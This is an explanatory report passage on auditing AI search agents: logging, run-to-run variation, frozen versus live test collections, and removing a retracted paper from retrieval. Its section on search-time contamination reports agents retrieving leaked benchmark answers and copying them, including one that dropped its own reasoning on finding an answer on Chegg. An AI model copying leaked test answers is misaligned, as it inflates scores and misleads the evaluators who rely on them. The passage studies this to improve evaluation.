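GPT-5.4 Thinking, tested on a smaller set of questions, averaged 11.8 queries per answer. It used the `site:` operator in 25% of its first-round queries and 55% of those in later rounds. For these queries, the log shows that the model, not the search engine, chose the website.

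Length is the most obvious drawback. A pipeline like Lewis and colleagues' might give the model five 100-word passages, which a person can read in about two minutes. GPT-5's searches in the BrowseComp-Plus tests returned up to about 56,000 tokens per question, or roughly 42,000 words, which would take a person about three hours to read. An automatic checker can process the text much faster, but the auditor then has to allow for the checker's mistakes.

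The record may also lack the text that the model read. This depends more on who runs the search tool than on who writes the queries. A company that runs its own search tool can save every result when it arrives, whether a fixed procedure or a model wrote the query. A company that uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's web search can save the page addresses but may not be able to save readable text. An agent that searches a company's own documents can therefore leave a better record than a fixed pipeline that uses a hosted web search.

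The hardest question to answer from a log is why the model searched where it did. OpenAI's search records list the agent's actions but not its reasons. Anthropic's sample response includes a statement that the model will look up Shannon's birth date, which explains little more than the query does. Even a full written explanation can be wrong, as Tsymboi and colleagues warn about the reasons T-Search attaches to its passages. Fixed pipelines that use embedding search have a milder version of this problem, because a similarity score doesn't explain why a passage matched.

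An auditor can get better evidence by changing one thing and running the search again, as Xiao and Yu did when they added a wrong suggestion to the user's request. A single trajectory would have shown the suggested name in the queries but not whether the model would have searched for it anyway. But Xiao and Yu controlled the search results, which an auditor of a live web search can't do.

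## Repeating a search and replacing its sources

Repeating a question is a useful check on a fixed pipeline with an unchanged index, but not on an agent that searches the open web. The model may write different queries, the search engine may return different results for the same query, and websites may change or remove their pages. These changes also make it hard for an owner who withdraws a source to tell whether the source still influences the answers.

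### Why two runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can often make it always pick the most probable token by setting the temperature parameter to zero, as Yang, Ki and colleagues did in *PERSONATRAIL* (2026), a test of agents that browse live websites. Some variation may remain, because tiny differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Changing one word in an early query can bring back different pages, which then influence the later queries.

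Shao and colleagues measured the search engine's contribution separately by sending 100 queries to Google twice with the same wording. They did this once with a short interval between the two searches and once with an interval of about a week.

| Results compared | Shared, short interval | Same position, short interval | Shared, one week | Same position, one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
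| Top 5 | 4.20 | 3.48 | 3.34 | 2.22 |
| Top 10 | 7.67 | 5.64 | 6.01 | 2.93 |

On average, more than two of the top ten results changed even within a short interval. For example, in a repeated search for the spy novelist E. Howard Hunt, Wikipedia stayed first but Goodreads rose from fourth place to second.

Small changes add up over a long search. Suppose an agent runs five searches, each depending on the top result of the one before, and results change independently. The chance that all five top results stay the same is 0.88⁵ ≈ 53% after a short interval and 0.77⁵ ≈ 27% after a week. The agent may still reach the same answer, since several pages often state the same fact.

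Shao and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 twice with their search tools, so that both the model and the search results could vary. The two final answers differed on 29.3% of 300 multi-hop questions. On longer tasks, the two answers' scores differed by 17.1 points on HealthBench and 9.8 points on ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Average scores can hide most of this variation, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In the test with 300 questions, about 88 answers changed. If 40 went from right to wrong, 40 from wrong to right and 8 from one wrong answer to another, the average score would not change.

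Let p_i be the probability that an agent answers question i correctly, and let n be the number of questions. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the average score between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

and the expected share of questions that one run gets right and another gets wrong is

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

Suppose an agent always gives the same answer to 240 of 300 questions and has an even chance of being right on the other 60. Its average score then has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, but two runs disagree on about 10% of the questions. A company comparing products may care mostly about the average, but a patient who asks one question could get a different answer by asking it again.

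Shao and colleagues' check on their grader has the same problem. They had GPT-4.1 grade the same answers twice, and the average scores differed by at most 1.3 points. They consider the grading fairly consistent, but individual grades could have changed more than the averages did.

Published figures for variation between runs mostly concern averages. *DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on fixed collections of webpages, where the search results for a given query can't change. Over three runs, the overall scores of three models had standard deviations of 0.83 to 1.33 points. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) asked seven commercial research agents to search the live web for the papers that a survey of a field should cover. Over three runs, the share of expert-cited papers that an agent found had a standard deviation of up to 3.01 points, which is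 large given that the best agent found only 20.9%. Live search probably accounts for some of the extra variation, but the two tests use different tasks and scores, so they can't show how much.

### When agents find the test answers online

A live test can also become easier because its answers are on the web. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves material from the test itself, such as a page that contains a question with its answer. The agent can then copy the answer instead of working it out.

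Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this in six sets of medical questions. They distinguished search results that pointed to likely sources of test material, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both the question and the answer. To find copies of a question, they measured the longest run of text that it shared with a retrieved page:

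$$\frac{\text{length of the longest shared run}}{\text{length of the question}}$$

A page that repeats 150 consecutive characters of a 200-character question scores 0.75. A language model then judged whether the page gave the answer. On one set of questions with human labels, this judge found 83.3% of the leaked answers and had no false positives.

The table gives the results for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent. The rates are shares of questions, calculated from the study's counts.

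| Benchmark | Questions | Results pointed to likely test material | Answer retrieved | Score without web search | Score with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
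| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

The third column overstates the problem, because it counts any result from sites that often host test data, such as GitHub. But retrieving leaked answers clearly raised accuracy. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time just after.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on questions with no suspicious search results, but those questions may have been harder. The agent retrieved the answer to three of the 149 questions, so direct copying can explain at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, leaving out the questions with retrieved answers lowers the score from 87% to about 85%, so most of the 15-point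 gain from web search remains.

Other agents had very different rates. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much. Valyu, which seems to search a restricted set of sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same questions, but its rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Finding the article behind a medical question is usually good research, so a test built from published articles can't easily separate contamination from a successful search.

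*TaxoBench* has a similar weakness. In 119 of 504 runs, the agents retrieved the survey whose sources they were supposed to find. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't affect the score directly, because a survey isn't on its own list of expected papers. But an agent that opened the survey could have copied papers from its references.

### Frozen collections and maintained tests

Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents in isolated collections, as BrowseComp-Plus does with its fixed corpus. *DR3-Eval* gives each of its 100 research tasks a separate collection. To build each one, Xie and colleagues started from files supplied by a volunteer, had a model generate search terms, and saved up to 100 web results for each term. They sorted the pages into useful evidence, misleading or outdated material, and irrelevant pages. They wrote the question last to ensure that the saved pages contained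 the evidence needed to answer it.

This design keeps the evidence and the search tool constant, and makes it unlikely that the collection includes a published answer key. It also lets researchers change one part at a time. When they enlarged the collections from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens without adding useful evidence, Claude Sonnet 4's overall score fell from 70.7 to 65.6, and the share of necessary documents it cited fell from 64.7% to 48.5%.

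Xie and colleagues also compared their collections with live web search on some of the English tasks, and concluded that the collections are a reliable substitute. The overall scores were close, at 48.3 and 48.0 for Qwen3-235B and 57.1 and 57.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Qwen3-235B's totals were similar partly because changes in its component scores offset each other. On the live web, the share of necessary documents it cited fell by 8.3 points, while its score for following instructions rose by 5.6.

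A frozen collection leaves out much of what makes a live search hard to repeat. The largest collections in *DR3-Eval* average 466 pages, and the agent searches them with an embedding retriever instead of a commercial search engine. Pages don't disappear, new evidence isn't added, and nobody can plant a document during the test. *DR3-Eval* also excludes tasks with several plausible interpretations, although real requests are often ambiguous. The model can still use its parametric knowledge when the pages are frozen. Xie and colleagues found that most models failed mainly because they made up claims instead of relying on the documents.

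Yang and colleagues run *PERSONATRAIL* on live websites and repair it as the sites change. Before each round of testing, software replays recorded visits without a language model. A task stays in the test if at least three of these replays reach their original final pages. If fewer succeed, a model checks whether the task is still possible by another route. The researchers can also replace a missing target, such as a discontinued product, with a similar one. They publish dated versions with a list of removed tasks so other researchers can use the same set.

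This keeps the tasks possible but doesn't preserve the pages, so a replay can reach the right address after the text there has changed. Scores from different versions may also cover different tasks, and removing broken tasks could gradually favour websites that rarely change.

### Withdrawing a retracted paper

A retraction shows how well an owner can replace a source. If a journal retracts a trial that found a migraine drug effective, a hospital whose assistant answers questions about migraine will want it to stop presenting the finding as sound. The finding could still reach an answer through the paper, a copy, another document's summary or the model's memory.

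In a fixed pipeline, the hospital has a full list of documents, so it can delete every passage of the paper from the index. It also has to search those documents for copies, such as an early draft under another title, and for summaries in reviews, guidelines and newsletters. The measure of shared text that Wang and colleagues used would help find copies, but not summaries in different words.

If the hospital only deletes the paper, a pipeline that returns the ten best passages will add the next best one, which may be a summary of the same trial. The model may also repeat the finding from its training, just as the model in the original index swap sometimes named a former leader after its copy of Wikipedia was updated. The hospital should therefore replace the paper with the retraction notice. Models usually answer from a clear document over what they learned in training, so a retrieved notice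 should correct most answers.

**An agent that searches the same index** can't retrieve the deleted paper either, but it can search several times, so it is more likely to find a summary that the hospital missed. If the model remembers the trial, it may search for it by name, which could turn up an old review or the retraction notice, depending on what the index contains. Agents rarely answered from memory in the test that removed all the supporting documents, but that test doesn't show what an agent would do if a summary of the withdrawn finding remained.

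Some agents also keep notes from earlier sessions. Yang and colleagues built a memory system that turns a user's browsing history into short records with titles, times and page addresses. If a similar system had recorded the trial's result, deleting the paper from the index would not remove that record, so the hospital would also have to clear or correct it.

**An agent limited to approved websites** may still be able to open the retracted paper, because journals usually leave such papers online with a notice. The hospital can't delete a page from a publisher's site. It can remove the whole journal from the allowlist, but it then loses the journal's sound papers, and copies and summaries remain available on other approved sites. Cached search may return a copy from before the retraction. Even with the current page, the model might read an excerpt that leaves out the notice.

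An unrestricted agent can find the paper, copies on other sites, and summaries in news articles and blogs. The hospital can block the addresses it knows about, but there may be copies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier contamination study. It looked for leaked answers only on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, so it would have missed the test questions that also appear on exam-preparation sites and forums.

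Shao and colleagues had to block a paper for a different reason. They had based 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants on its supplementary data, so an agent that found the paper could have copied the answers. In their own search tools, they blocked every result that pointed to the paper or its data, but they couldn't do this in closed commercial products. None of those products cited the paper, though they could have read it without citing it.

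With the paper blocked, the agent could still research the same variants. In one printed example, it cited gene databases, a children's hospital's website and other papers. Those sources were legitimate for the test, but if an owner wants to withdraw a false finding, the agent could find it on similar pages and repeat it in the answer.

| System | The paper | Copies and summaries | The model's memory |
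|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The owner can delete it | The owner can find and delete them | Can affect the answer |
| Agent over the same index | The owner can delete it | The owner can delete them, but must also check the agent's saved notes | Can affect the queries and the answer |
| Agent limited to approved websites | Available if an approved site hosts it | Available on any approved site | Can affect the queries and the answer |
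| Unrestricted agent | Available unless the owner blocks every address | Available across the web | Can affect the queries and the answer |

One advantage of open search is that a web agent may find the retraction notice on its own, whereas a hospital that hasn't heard about the retraction will leave the paper in its index.

The hospital also can't confirm a withdrawal from one answer that omits the retracted finding, because answers vary between runs. If the finding still appears in 10% of runs, 20 independent runs would all miss it 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 runs. The hospital should word the question in several ways and save the retrieved passages, so that it can tell whether a finding that reappears came from a document or more likely from the model's memory.

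### What archives and saved trajectories restore

A saved trajectory lets an auditor inspect a past search after the web has changed, but only if it includes the text of the results and opened pages as the model received them. Wang and colleagues could examine Tongyi DeepResearch's searches step by step because the agent records them. In one case, the agent found an answer on the study-help site Chegg and immediately abandoned its earlier reasoning. The commercial agents returned only answers, summaries and lists of visited pages, so the researchers couldn't follow those agents' reasoning in the same way.

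Public web archives can supply an older copy of a page if they saved one near the right date, but they usually can't show which results a search engine returned that day or which excerpt the model read. If the search provider supplies readable text, the owner can avoid this problem by saving each page when the agent retrieves it.

When a paper is retracted, the hospital can also search saved trajectories for the paper's address and title, find every answer whose research included it, and revise those reports. This catches answers that used the paper without citing it. But the archive still contains the retracted text, so the hospital should mark that text as withdrawn and keep it out of the index that the assistant searches.

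An experimenter can also use a trajectory to partly rerun a search, by giving the model the saved history up to a certain step and seeing how it continues from the same evidence. The saved results cover only the recorded queries, though, so the experimenter needs a live search as soon as the model writes a new one. If a model had a 90% chance of repeating each recorded query, it would repeat 14 in a row only 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 23% of the time.

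To make new queries repeatable as well, the owner would have to save the whole collection, its index and the search software. That is impractical for the open web, and a saved collection would not include retraction notices published later.
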